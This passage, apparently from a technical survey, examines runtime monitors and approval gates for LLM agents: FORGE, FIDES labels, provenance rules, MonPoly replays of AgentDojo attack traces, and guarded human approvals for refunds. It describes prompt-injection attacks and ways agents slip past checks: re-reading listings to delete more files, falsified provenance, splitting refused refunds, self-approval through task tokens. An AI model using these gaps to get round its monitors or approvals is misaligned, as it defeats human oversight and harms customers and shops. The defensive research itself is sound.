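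Most of these rules concern eligibility, consent and payment methods, so the test is stronger evidence for gates that use a run's history than for tracking tainted data. In the retail tasks, for example, FORGE blocked 24 calls because of where a refund would go. The rules also have gaps. Under the airline rules, a customer's "yes" anywhere earlier in the conversation counts as confirmation of any later change. Both companies' written policies allow only one tool call at a time, but the researchers wrote no rule for this, and about a third of the airline turns with tool calls violated that policy, with or without FORGE.

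The checks add little time or cost. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. With the checks, an average airline conversation took 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1 and cost 26.6 cents instead of 25.7.

The test with several agents used MALADE, a system in which five agents consult drug labels to judge whether a class of drugs causes a given side effect. The policy required the agent that queries the US drug regulator's database to register for approval in each new session. Across 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 queries without approval. With FORGE, the monitor blocked 40 such queries, and the agents registered and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE, which raised the average trial's time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and its cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. The graph ties an approval to the session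 that obtained it, so an old approval can't unlock a new session. But the agent got its approval by calling a tool repeatedly until the tool granted it, so the test involved no real judgement about access. It shows that agents can complete a required step after a denial.

### Why labels spread

A model's reply may depend on any text in its context, and the orchestrator can't tell which parts the model used. FORGE therefore draws an arrow to each reply from every message in the history the model received. After an agent reads an untrusted email, everything it does while that email is in context is tainted. For refunds, this over-tainting makes every payment count as untrusted, as the strict branch labels described earlier did.

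In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present FIDES, a system with which they try to keep the labels from spreading. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. A result is trusted only if all its sources are, and only people who may read every source may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, whose agent reads an email from Priya with a confidential sales preview and an email from Marco with a question. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may therefore read a reply based on both, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own.

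If a tool result would change the label of the agent's context, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass that name to another tool, so a refund agent could forward a complaint to the warehouse without reading it, and the agent's context would stay trusted.

Hiding the data is enough only for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, where the same calls and final response work whatever the data contain. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" isn't data-independent, because the right calls depend on what the tasks are. For tasks like this, FIDES has a separate model with no tools, which reads the variable and answers in a fixed format. If the refund agent uses this model to check whether a complaint describes a fault, and accepts only yes or no, text planted in the complaint can't supply a new card number.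 It can still change the answer and so affect which steps the workflow takes, which is the implicit flow described earlier.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every planted attack in AgentDojo when its policy checks were on. With the checks on, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the checks off, the other parts of FIDES reduced task completion by 6.3%.

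In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) presented FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework. A trial version for GitHub's Copilot command-line tool doesn't yet cover all tools, so it lacks complete mediation. It also depends on coarse labels, marking content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. If an employee copies an outsider's bug report into a private repository, any instruction planted in the report is labeled trusted.

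### Checking arguments instead of the whole context

Palumbo and colleagues accept that the context is tainted and check each action's arguments. Under their provenance policy, the user must have requested the kind of effect the action would have, such as a deletion or a payment. The target must normally come from the user's request or from records that the operator maintains. An agent that has read a hostile email is therefore still allowed to pay an account that the user named.

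Users often describe a target without naming it, as in "delete the largest file". The right identifier then comes from a tool's listing, but so does every wrong one, so the monitor can't tell them apart by origin alone. Instead, it works out from the listing which file is largest and compares that file with the agent's choice. This check had two loopholes. If the agent read the listing again after deleting the file, the next file became the largest and the agent could delete that too. And if a search returned only the attacker's record, that record matched the description because there was nothing to compare it with. The final policy denies the action if any listing in the context points to a different record.

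The researchers compared this policy with FIDES's labelling rules on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, workplace and Slack tasks. They ran each configuration five times with GPT-4o on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked ones. In every configuration below, the orchestrator repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Configuration | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Mean run time |
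|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.93 s |
| Plus a model-chosen list of allowed tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.40 s |
| Plus FORGE with FIDES's rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.18 s |
| Plus FORGE with the provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.70 s |

The provenance policy cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent also failed a quarter of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack could do. It may well be for an agent that moves money. For an agent that books meeting rooms, the simple list of allowed tools already removes most of the risk and loses half as many tasks, although it guarantees nothing because an attacker can still misuse a tool on the list. The benchmark's attacks were also fixed in advance and not adapted to any of these defences.

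Palumbo and colleagues applied FIDES's rules to AgentDojo's standard agent, which puts tool results straight into the context. FIDES hides untrusted results to keep their labels from spreading, so the low score doesn't measure FIDES itself. It does show how much strict labels lower the score when nothing stops them from spreading.

Agents seldom recovered from these denials. Under the provenance policy, only 36 of the 151 harmless runs with a denial still completed the task, compared with 52 of 68 airline trials on τ²-bench. This is probably because an airline agent can fix its mistake by looking up a booking or asking for consent, while an agent that needs an account number from an untrusted invoice can't make the invoice trusted by trying again.

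Most of the remaining 0.9% are Slack attacks that the benchmark counted as successful because the agent attempted the calls, although FORGE blocked all of them. The 10 attacks out of 4,745 that actually succeeded got the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which, like the airline chatbot's false promise, never passed through a gate. In a version of the test without the repeated request, the agent also made three hotel bookings for the attacker. The policy allowed them because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue, the dates matched the user's, and no rule checked the user's criteria of price and rating.

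### Labels with probabilities

Some policies depend on a model's judgment, which can be wrong. In a case study with the personal assistant OpenClaw, one of FORGE's rules used a language model to check whether a reply to an employee's manager revealed why the employee was unavailable. The check caught a draft that mentioned medical appointments, and the agent's next attempt listed only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a cleverly worded reply could get past the check, and they leave its error rate under attack as an open problem.

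*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no labels with bounds on probabilities. The monitor calculates the highest probability of a violation those bounds allow and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

In their example, file A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and a redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. An agent redacts A, merges it with B and sends the result to a vendor. The result is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive. If these facts are independent, the calculation is:

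- Redacted A is still sensitive: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- The merged file is sensitive: 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

But the tool may fail on the kind of data that A contains. In the worst case, every failure falls on a sensitive file, which raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.1. The cases where B is sensitive may also never overlap with those failures, so the probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the company blocks files at 30% or more, it would block this one under the worst-case calculation but release it if it assumed independence. The two calculations can differ much more than this. Assuming independence, running the same redaction tool twice on a file reduces the risk from 10% to 1%, but a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again.

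Calculating the exact worst case soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations doubles with every added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve a simpler problem that tracks only single facts and pairs. The resulting risk estimate may be too high but never too low, so any error leads to extra blocking. On shell commands from the Intercode benchmark, with the risk limit set at 20%, the method blocked every run whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit and no others. A simulation that assumed the facts were independent caught only 60% of the runs over the limit. The method took 221 milliseconds on average, far longer than FORGE's ordinary checks.

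These scores measure how well the method calculates the worst case, not how well it prevents leaks. The researchers generated the classifier probabilities at random and used the exact calculation as the correct answer. They left out runs with more than 12 input facts and rules, for which they couldn't calculate it. The method is weaker on long runs, where the bound can climb towards 100%. If an agent merges twenty files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that the result is sensitive is already 100%. The method also assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail, but an attacker who writes the document a classifier judges may be able to.

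### From written policy to formal rules

FORGE enforces the Datalog rules, which may differ from the company's written policy. Palumbo and colleagues let a language model translate the policy into Datalog and then check the translation for coverage (every requirement has a rule) and faithfulness (every rule matches its requirement).

The pipeline checks coverage by splitting the policy into numbered requirements and labeling each rule with the number of the requirement it came from. The labels reveal any requirement or rule that lacks a counterpart. The pipeline checks faithfulness by giving a model only the rule, having it describe the rule in plain language, and comparing that description with the original text. Hiding the original keeps the model from reading the intended meaning into a faulty rule.

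The pipeline also looks at recorded runs, because a rule can be logically correct and still never apply, for instance if it searches for customer messages under the wrong sender name. Finally, a language model judges each decision in the recorded runs against the written policy, and the pipeline revises the rules until they match its judgments or someone decides that the model was wrong.

The researchers translated the airline policy into rules five times and tried each version on three new tasks, with five trials per task. The versions succeeded in 67% to 100% of trials, averaging 89%, while handwritten rules succeeded in all of them. Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. With the worst version, all five trials of that task failed.

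The main error was that the translated rules required an accepted reason, such as illness, for every cancellation. The written policy requires one only when the customer is relying on travel insurance. The checks missed this because the recorded runs contained three attempted cancellations and the judge had classed all three as violations, so even a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched its verdicts. The translator and the judge were also the same model, so comparing them would not reveal a misreading they shared.

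A shop that translates its refund policy this way should therefore test each rule on at least one refund the rule should allow and one it should block. A person needs to choose these cases from the written policy, because recorded runs may not include an exception that the translation got wrong.

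## Replays of recorded agent runs

A shop that stores traces of its refund conversations can test a rule on them before letting the rule block anything. In an offline replay, a program reads through each trace and notes where the rule would have raised a violation. No agent or language model runs, so the shop can test the rule on thousands of conversations cheaply and without delaying anyone's refund.

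### From stored trace to verdict

A replay has three steps:

1. A conversion program turns each relevant tool call into a typed event. A call to `send_money`, for example, becomes a "financial" event, with the payee attached if the rule needs it.
2. A monitor reads the events in order and evaluates the rule at each one.
3. A scoring program compares the violations with labels stored alongside the traces, such as whether an attack succeeded.

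For the second step, Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits and sums. In *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (2017), Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu give the example of a bank that limits each user's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days. Adapted to refunds, with times in hours, their formula becomes:

`(s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,24] refund(u,a) AND tp(i)) AND NOT s <= 250`

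The formula describes a violation, in which the sum s of all amounts a refunded to customer u in the last 24 hours exceeds $250. If the log contains a $140 refund to Mia at hour 9 and another at hour 15, MonPoly reports hour 15, the sum of $280 and Mia's name. The term `tp(i)` keeps the two refunds distinct. Without it, MonPoly would treat the amounts as a set, count $140 only once and miss the violation. The formula is slightly stricter than the shop's daily limit because its 24-hour window can include refunds from both sides of midnight.

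MonPoly can also read events as they happen, and *Maris* (2025) checks rules written in the same logic inside a running multi-agent system. Basin and colleagues describe a study with Google that split more than 26 billion logged events among separate copies of the monitor.

### What happens after a denial

Because the recorded runs are fixed, a replay can compare several rules on the same behaviour. Any difference in the results comes from the rules, not from chance in the model's replies. *SafeMCP* (2026) points out that if a gate ends the run at the first violation, a replay also reproduces what the gate would do live, because the gate only cuts the recorded run short.

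If the orchestrator instead returns an error and lets the agent continue, the recording no longer applies after the error. Suppose a recorded agent pays $140 without approval and sends a receipt. If a live gate had blocked the payment, the agent might have asked the clerk, tried two payments of $70 or given up, and the recording contains none of these responses.

*LEANGUARD* ran live tests of five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. When a denial stated only that the call had not run, the agents later met the missing requirement and completed 34 of 620 denied actions (5.5%). When the denial named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 48 of 526 (9.1%). The rules were the same in both tests, so a replay of the rules alone could not have predicted the difference.

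Agents can also get stuck. In a test in *MENTOR* (2026), a guard blocked 50 calls in a row from one agent. In *AgentGuard* (2026), which describes a live guard for coding agents, reviewers found that 55 of 300 runs lost harmless work. The paper concludes that the main remaining problem is that agents give up on feasible work after the guard fires. In simulated military missions, however, four in five refused episodes still reached a permitted outcome (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026).

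A high detection rate is a poor guide to how many tasks agents will complete. In a live test of web agents in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a guard blocked 72% of the proposed actions that broke the policy, but the share of tasks completed within the policy rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%.

A fair replay must also withhold later events from the monitor, since a live gate would not have them. Rules that check only past events meet this requirement automatically, but a language model that judges stored runs may receive the whole trace. In *HINTBench* (2026), the best score fell from 80.3 on complete traces to 64.4 on partial ones, using a 100-point scale that penalises both missed risks and false alarms.

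### Five rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues replayed AgentDojo's published GPT-4o runs that had no defence. Of these, 123 were benign and 6,680 were attacked, and the attack succeeded in 1,931 of the attacked runs. All five rules require an approval before a risky action.

| Risky action | Examples | Fired on successful attacks | Fired on benign runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying something | Delete, cancel | 15.9% | 4.1% |
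| Removing a protection | Disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| Committing money | Transfer, pay | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | Email, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Changing settings or devices | Set, execute | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| Any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The last column is the benign firing rate, the share of harmless runs on which a policy raises at least one violation. It estimates how many runs a gate would interrupt, not how many tasks would fail, because an interrupted agent might get approval and finish.

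The false-alarm rate is measured over whole runs, so even a small error rate per call adds up. If each of n harmless calls independently has a probability p of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one in the run is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) explains. With 15 calls and a 1% chance on each, that is about 14%.

The 29.3% false-alarm rate comes from 36 of only 123 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.0% to 37.8%. Kekatos and colleagues consider this too high for a gate and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review. Reviewers would still face many false alarms if attacks were rare. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack and the rest were benign, 1,000 runs would produce about seven correct alarms and 290 false ones.

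The results were most extreme in banking, where the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and on 79.2% of benign runs (19 of 24). Attackers want the banking agent to move money, which is also its normal job. In travel, the rules fired on 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. A refund agent is closer to the banking agent, because most of its successful runs end in a payment.

In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, and in 29.9% no rule fired. A gate could in principle have acted in the first two groups. But the rules also fire on ordinary work, so the user's own task, rather than the attack, may have triggered some of the early warnings.

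These figures also depend on the conversion program, which classified tools by words in their names. Its list of approval words included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matches "slack", so the program counted 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals. This suppressed every later violation in those runs. After the researchers fixed this and a similar error, detection rose from 61.6% to 70.1% and benign firing fell from 31.7% to 29.3%. They also labelled 54 tool names by hand, and the program's labels matched theirs for 47. Using the hand labels would have raised detection to 79.9% and benign firing to 43.9%.

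### Approval rules without recorded approvals

The monitor reports a violation of one of the five rules when

risky(a) ∧ ¬◆approved(a),

that is, when the agent performs a risky action a and there is no earlier approval. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs that Kekatos and colleagues examined records an approval, and each contains only one message from the user, so nobody had a chance to give one after the agent proposed an action. The second condition therefore always holds, and the formula reduces to risky(a). A list of risky words in tool names would give the same verdicts.

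This is the study's main finding. The 70.1% and 29.3% measure how often attacks and ordinary tasks use risky types of action, and they provide almost no evidence about the value of rules that depend on history. The traces also lack timestamps, so a monitor can't use them to test whether an approval has expired.

A second collection, STAC, has the same problem. It contains 483 attack chains in which ordinary-looking calls lead to a harmful last step. The rules fired on that step in 347 chains (71.8%), but only six chains contain a call whose name suggests an approval. One of them, chain 395, shows how a single event changes the verdict:

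| Recorded call | Event for the monitor | Verdict as recorded | Verdict without the approval event |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_db` | None | | |
| `read` | None | | |
| `confirm_for_deletion` | Approval | No violation | (event removed) |
| `delete` | Destructive action | No violation | Violation |

Since every chain in STAC ends in a harmful step, the verdict recorded as "correct" is a missed attack. The conversion program inferred the approval from the name of a tool the agent itself had called. The resulting event doesn't record who confirmed the deletion or which data they agreed to delete.

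Two other monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, fired on the same 347 chains. This agreement is evidence that the software evaluates the rules correctly, but not that the rules themselves are right. STAC also contains no benign runs, so it can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate that goes with the 71.8%. In a third collection, R-Judge, the rules fired on 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Many of the unsafe records contain bad advice or private information, which rules about action types can't detect.

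### Rules about payees and elapsed time

AgentDojo's traces do record some useful history, such as the account numbers that a transaction lookup returned. Kekatos and colleagues used this to narrow the rule on payments, so that it fires only when

transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆known_payee(p),

meaning that the agent pays a payee p who has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. They wrote a similar rule for emails to addresses that had not appeared in the user's contacts or calendar.

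| Rule | Fired on successful attacks | Fired on benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment (banking) | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee (banking) | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing data (workspace) | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient (workspace) | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule nearly halved the false alarms, from 11 to 6 of 25 benign runs, but it missed 53 more successful attacks. Across all the models in AgentDojo's records, it removed false alarms on 75 of 700 benign banking runs, and the email rule did so on 37 of 1,376 workspace runs. Kekatos and colleagues report very small p-values for these changes because no run changed in the other direction. That was guaranteed, since a narrower rule can fire only where the broader one already did, so the size of the reduction is more informative than the p-values.

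The gain was smaller when the other rules remained active, because they often fired on the same benign runs. With both refinements, the full set of rules fired on 32.4% of benign banking and workspace runs, down from 40.8%, while detection fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%.

The researchers had to write their own logs to test rules about elapsed time. They tested the 24-hour consent rule described earlier, an authorisation that expires after eight hours, and a limit of two commands to a device in six hours. MonPoly flagged a third command within five hours but accepted commands spread further apart. A shop could use the same formula to find customers who receive three refunds in an afternoon.

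MonPoly gave the expected verdict on all 1,400 synthetic traces. The researchers wrote the traces to match the policies, so this is evidence that the monitor handles time limits correctly, but it doesn't show how often agents break them.

### Provenance tied to a lookup

The payee rule relies on the trace to show where an account number came from. Outsiders can falsify recorded provenance, because they write some of the text that ends up in a trace. Kekatos and colleagues therefore define a known payee more strictly:

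known(p) ↔ ◆(lookup(t) ∧ ○result(t, p))

The symbol ○ means "at the next event". The payee p counts as known only if the agent issued a lookup t earlier and the next event was that lookup's result and contained p. Text that isn't the result of a lookup doesn't count as provenance, even if it is formatted like an account record. For refunds, the payout card would have to appear in the response to the agent's own query for the order. If an orchestrator runs several lookups at once, results may arrive out of order, so it would need to match each result to its call by an identifier.

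The stricter definition stopped every falsification that had worked in the researchers' tests. On the original traces, detection and firing on benign runs did not change. Replaying untampered traces therefore can't distinguish the sound rule from the unsound one, so tests need to include falsified records. The stricter definition also doesn't help if an attacker controls the service that the agent queries, or if the lookup returns a field that the customer filled in.

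A record matching each call to its result is useful only if nobody can change it later. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) creates a signed receipt for each tool call, containing the call's identifier, its arguments, the time and a digest of the output (a short fingerprint that changes if the output does). Its signing interface cannot sign the model's own prose or untrusted tool text. A signature can reveal later tampering, but it can't correct an entry that was false when it was signed. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore assumes that the program running the agent and the logger are trustworthy during the run.

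### Twelve fields for a useful trace

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event. For the refund workflow, they would make the following checks possible:

| Field | What a monitor could check |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Whether the clerk's approval is less than 24 hours old |
| `actor` | Whether a clerk, and not the agent, gave the approval |
| `tool` | Whether the payment went through the permitted payment tool |
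| `action` | Whether the call paid money or only read a record |
| `object` | Whether the approval and the payment concern the same order |
| `recipient` | Whether the money went to the customer who placed the order |
| `source` | Whether the card number came from the order lookup or the chat |
| `approval_id` | Whether the payment has its own approval, which no earlier payment used |
| `session_id` | Whether the payout card was on file before this conversation |
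| `state_before` | Whether the order was still unrefunded when the payment began |
| `state_after` | Whether the payment changed the order's status as intended |
| `trust_domain` | Whether a value came from the shop's systems or from outside |

The studied collections of recorded agent runs include the tool and action, and sometimes the object and recipient, but no timestamps, approval identifiers, session identifiers, states or trust domains.

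The list has no field for the amount, which a monitor needs to check the $250 limit. The monitor could calculate it from the states before and after the payment if they include the customer's refund total, but recording the call's arguments is simpler. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, already defines fields for a tool call's arguments and identifier. Its draft *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds identifiers for the agent and the conversation. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends many of the same fields as Kekatos and colleagues, plus confidentiality labels and checkpoints that a run can return to.

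A replay can reproduce a gate's decisions exactly if the trace is detailed enough. *LEANGUARD* keeps a journal of the evidence behind its decisions, and a replay of that journal reproduced all 7,720 decisions from its live runs. *LEANGUARD* then searched the replayed denials for small changes that would have made the calls permissible, such as refunding to the original payment method, and found one for 88 of the 252 calls that the gate had denied because of an argument's value. The agents never received these suggestions, so the replay can't show whether they would have used them.

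## Human approval as part of the workflow's state

An approval barrier is a step that blocks until an authorised person or rule has decided. When a clerk has to approve a refund, the answer may come within two minutes or after the weekend. In the meantime, the server running the agent may restart, the customer may ask for more money, or the shop may change its refund policy. The orchestrator therefore has to store the pending decision with the rest of the workflow's state and check exactly what the clerk approved before it makes the payment.

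### Pausing for a clerk

In LangGraph, a node pauses by calling the `interrupt` function with a question for the reviewer, as LangChain's *Interrupts* explains. LangGraph saves a checkpoint, returns the question to the program that started the run and waits indefinitely. To continue, that program calls the graph again with the reviewer's answer and the same thread ID, the identifier under which LangGraph stored the checkpoint. The answer can be yes, no or a corrected version of the agent's proposal. Production systems need to keep checkpoints in a database, since a checkpoint in memory is lost when the process ends.

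Temporal, a workflow engine, keeps a history of every event in a workflow. Phillip's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* describes how a workflow waits for a person's decision. The worker, the process that executes the workflow's code, hands the task back to Temporal's server and uses no computing time on it. When the decision arrives as a message, a worker replays the event history to rebuild the state and continues from where the workflow paused. Replay works only if the code makes the same choices every time, so database queries and network calls go into separate functions called activities. The server also stores timers, which in Phillip's sample trigger reminders and pass the request to a backup approver if the first one doesn't answer in time.

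AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* describes how Amazon's workflow service, AWS Step Functions, uses a task token to pause a workflow. The workflow sends this random string to an outside system and waits until somebody returns it with a success or failure message. It can wait for up to a year, at no extra cost according to AWS, but the developer can set a shorter limit after which it fails. In AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, the workflow emails a person and waits for a response.

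An agent that can read the token and call the service that accepts it could approve its own refund. AWS accepts tokens only from the same AWS account, which doesn't prevent this if the agent runs in that account. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* also recommends restricting who may modify a workflow. Anyone who can modify the workflow can delete its approval step.

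If nobody answers an approval request, the safe result is to move no money. The sample in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* waits five minutes by default and then cancels the action.

### Steps that run twice

A LangGraph node that resumes after an interrupt starts again from its first line, as a retried node does. Suppose the approval node reserves $150 of the customer's $250 daily limit and then asks the clerk. When the clerk approves, the node runs again and tries to reserve another $150. That would bring the total to $300, so the gate denies the refund that the clerk has just approved. With a $120 refund, both reservations would fit, and the second would wrongly use up another $120 of the customer's limit for that day without anybody noticing.

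LangChain gives the similar example of a node that writes an audit record before it pauses and another every time it resumes. It advises putting such effects after the interrupt or in a separate node, or making them idempotent, so that repeating them changes nothing further. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer complains that this forces the team to split nodes in two. The team had found an internal flag that is true when a node resumes, but it is also true when LangGraph retries a node.

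LangGraph also matches answers to questions by position, so a node that asks several questions can match an answer to the wrong one. Suppose a node asks the clerk to approve the amount and then the card. If the node skips the amount question when it resumes, LangGraph uses the clerk's "yes" to the amount as the answer to the card question.

The payment request still needs an idempotency key, because moving the payment into its own node doesn't make it safe to retry after a crash. Every attempt must send the same key, so the node can't generate a new random one each time. Phillip recommends building the key from the workflow's identifier and the step's identifier. If one step refunds two items in a loop, the key must also include the item, or the payment service will treat the second refund as a repeat of the first. Phillip also suggests querying the outside system before acting. This check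 is weaker on its own because parallel runs can both query the system before either pays, as with the daily limit.

### Reversing a step

Some failures leave a workflow half finished. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a method for this in *Sagas* (1987), a paper on long-running database transactions. They split a long transaction into steps T₁ to Tₙ and give each step that may need reversing a compensating action C. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

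T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ  or  T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

Either every step completes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. For refunds, the pairs might be:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve $150 of the daily limit | Release the reservation |
| Open a ticket for the clerk | Close the ticket |
| Pay $150 to the customer | Charge the customer $150 |
| Email the receipt | Email a correction |

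If the clerk refuses, the orchestrator closes the ticket and releases the reservation, and little harm is done. After the payment, compensation is much less reliable, because the customer may have cancelled the card or may dispute the charge. Compensating actions also need idempotency keys, or a retry could charge the customer twice. And compensation doesn't erase what happened in between, such as another refund failing because the reservation was using up the limit. So it is still best to get approval before the payment.

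### When the request changes after the approval

Suppose the agent asks for approval of a $150 refund at 10:00. The clerk approves at 10:05, and the orchestrator sets `approved` to true. At 10:06 the customer asks for another $30 for return postage, and the agent changes `amount` from 150 to 180. The payment node reads both fields and pays $180.

Every check on the workflow's structure passes, even though nobody approved the extra $30. The run took only permitted transitions, every path to the payment on this branch goes through the approval step, and the total is below $250.

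To prevent this, the orchestrator has to tie the approval to the details the clerk approved. The orchestrator computes a hash of the order number, amount, currency and card when the clerk decides, and again just before the payment. The $180 request has a different hash, so the gate blocks it and sends it back to the clerk, ideally with the change from $150 to $180 marked. The hash has to cover everything that matters to the decision. If it leaves out the card, for example, the agent can still change where the money goes.

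Temporal's agent sample accepts a decision only if it includes the identifier of the pending request, so a late click on an old request can't approve a new one. This check wouldn't help if the agent edited the amount while the request was open. In Phillip's document sample, the decision contains the approver's address, a status, a comment and a time, but no document version. The receiving code stores every decision that arrives, so a late approval of the first version could count for a resubmitted second version.

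Hashing the request can't detect changes outside it. If an employee refunds the order by hand at 10:10, the agent's request still has the same amount, card and hash, so the gate has to query the order again before it pays. The policy may also change. If the shop lowers the clerk's limit from $200 to $120 at 10:10, it has to decide whether earlier approvals remain valid, and a gate can apply that decision only if each approval records the policy version.

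Refusals need a defined scope too. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If a clerk refuses a refund and the refusal covers only the original call, the agent can still split the refund into smaller payments.

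### An approval that the payment step can verify

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine several of these safeguards in the guarded-commit design. They point out that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify the artifact, the path or the policy version that she approved. The artifact is whatever the action will use, such as a code change or, for the shop, the refund request. In their design, a refund would go through these steps:

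1. A transaction manager, separate from the agent, pins the policy version and the current end of the ledger. The ledger is append-only, so programs can add records but can't change old ones.
2. A validator checks that the plan has the right approval barrier on every path to the payment.
3. The clerk sees a fixed set of evidence, and the system stores it together with the version of the software that displayed it.
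4. The clerk approves, edits or rejects the refund. The system appends a record with the decision, the clerk's identity and credentials, the policy version, the time and the hash of the approved artifact.
5. The runtime records which steps the run actually took. The language model never supplies this path.
6. A commit adapter, the only component that holds the credential for the payment service, checks the record and pays.

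The adapter pays only if four conditions hold:

1. **Coverage.** The recorded path belongs to the validated plan and matches exactly one path obligation. It contains a decision from an approval barrier that is eligible for that path.
2. **Pinning.** The decision used the policy version and ledger position that the transaction pinned at the start.
3. **Artifact identity.** The artifact matches the hash in the approval record. If the clerk edited it, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter uses only the result.
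4. **Safe reuse or automation.** If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it has passed the tests for that source.

Artifact identity stops the $180 payment in the example. But if the clerk had changed the amount from $150 to $180 while approving the refund, the adapter would have paid $180.

Pinning keeps a transaction on one policy version, so a refund that starts under version 7 can still finish under it after the shop has introduced version 8. That makes the decision easy to audit later, but a shop that needs a change to take effect immediately would have to cancel the open transactions. The four conditions also don't include querying the order again, so the shop would need to add that check to catch the employee's manual refund.

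The adapter derives the payment's idempotency key from the hash of the approval record, so a retry of the same approval sends the same key and a new approval produces a new one. This prevents a double payment only if the payment service honours the key.

All of this works only if the agent can't pay without the adapter, a requirement Bindschaedler and colleagues call credential confinement. Before agents, the person who approved a code merge usually also held the token that authorised it, but now the agent's process may hold the token while a person reviews the code elsewhere. They note that in coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, the terminal typically runs with access to the user's credentials. They suggest short-lived tokens tied to one transaction and artifact, network rules that let only the adapter reach the service, and a sandbox from which the agent can't read the credential.

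With the credential confined, an attacker who takes over the orchestrator can block refunds but can't forge an approval. The guarantee fails if the attacker controls the transaction manager, the validator, the adapter or the service that writes the ledger. The design also allows only one decision-maker per barrier, so separation of duty would need an extension. A valid record establishes who approved what, but it doesn't establish that the approval was right. Quinto and colleagues also propose keeping approvals and the material shown to the approver as lasting records, but leave the implementation for future work.

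### Reusing an earlier decision

People may have to decide the same question repeatedly, so the guarded-commit design lets the orchestrator reuse a decision if three tests pass:

- The policy version is the same.
- The old and new cases are identical after a program has removed irrelevant differences such as line endings.
- The earlier reviewer's credentials are sufficient for this barrier and pass a freshness test.

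The system then appends a new record for the current case. This record must be traceable to an original human decision or an automatic rule that the policy permits. If any test fails, a person decides again.

The comparison is safe only if it includes everything relevant to the decision. Suppose the shop compares the product, the fault and the amount but leaves out the customer's history. A clerk's approval for one customer's first broken grinder would then also apply to another customer's fifth.

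### Replaying 271,035 recorded cases

The validator test on 999 synthetic plans, described earlier, used injected faults and found no errors in the coverage algorithm. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 271,035 public traces: 33,056 code changes written by agents, 236,532 machine translations that Wikipedia editors had revised, and 1,447 traces of people responding to writing suggestions. They calculated how many reviews the system would have avoided and how often its decision would have differed from the recorded human decision.

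| Workload | Reviews avoided by reuse | Disagreements, as a share of all cases | Reviews avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreements, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

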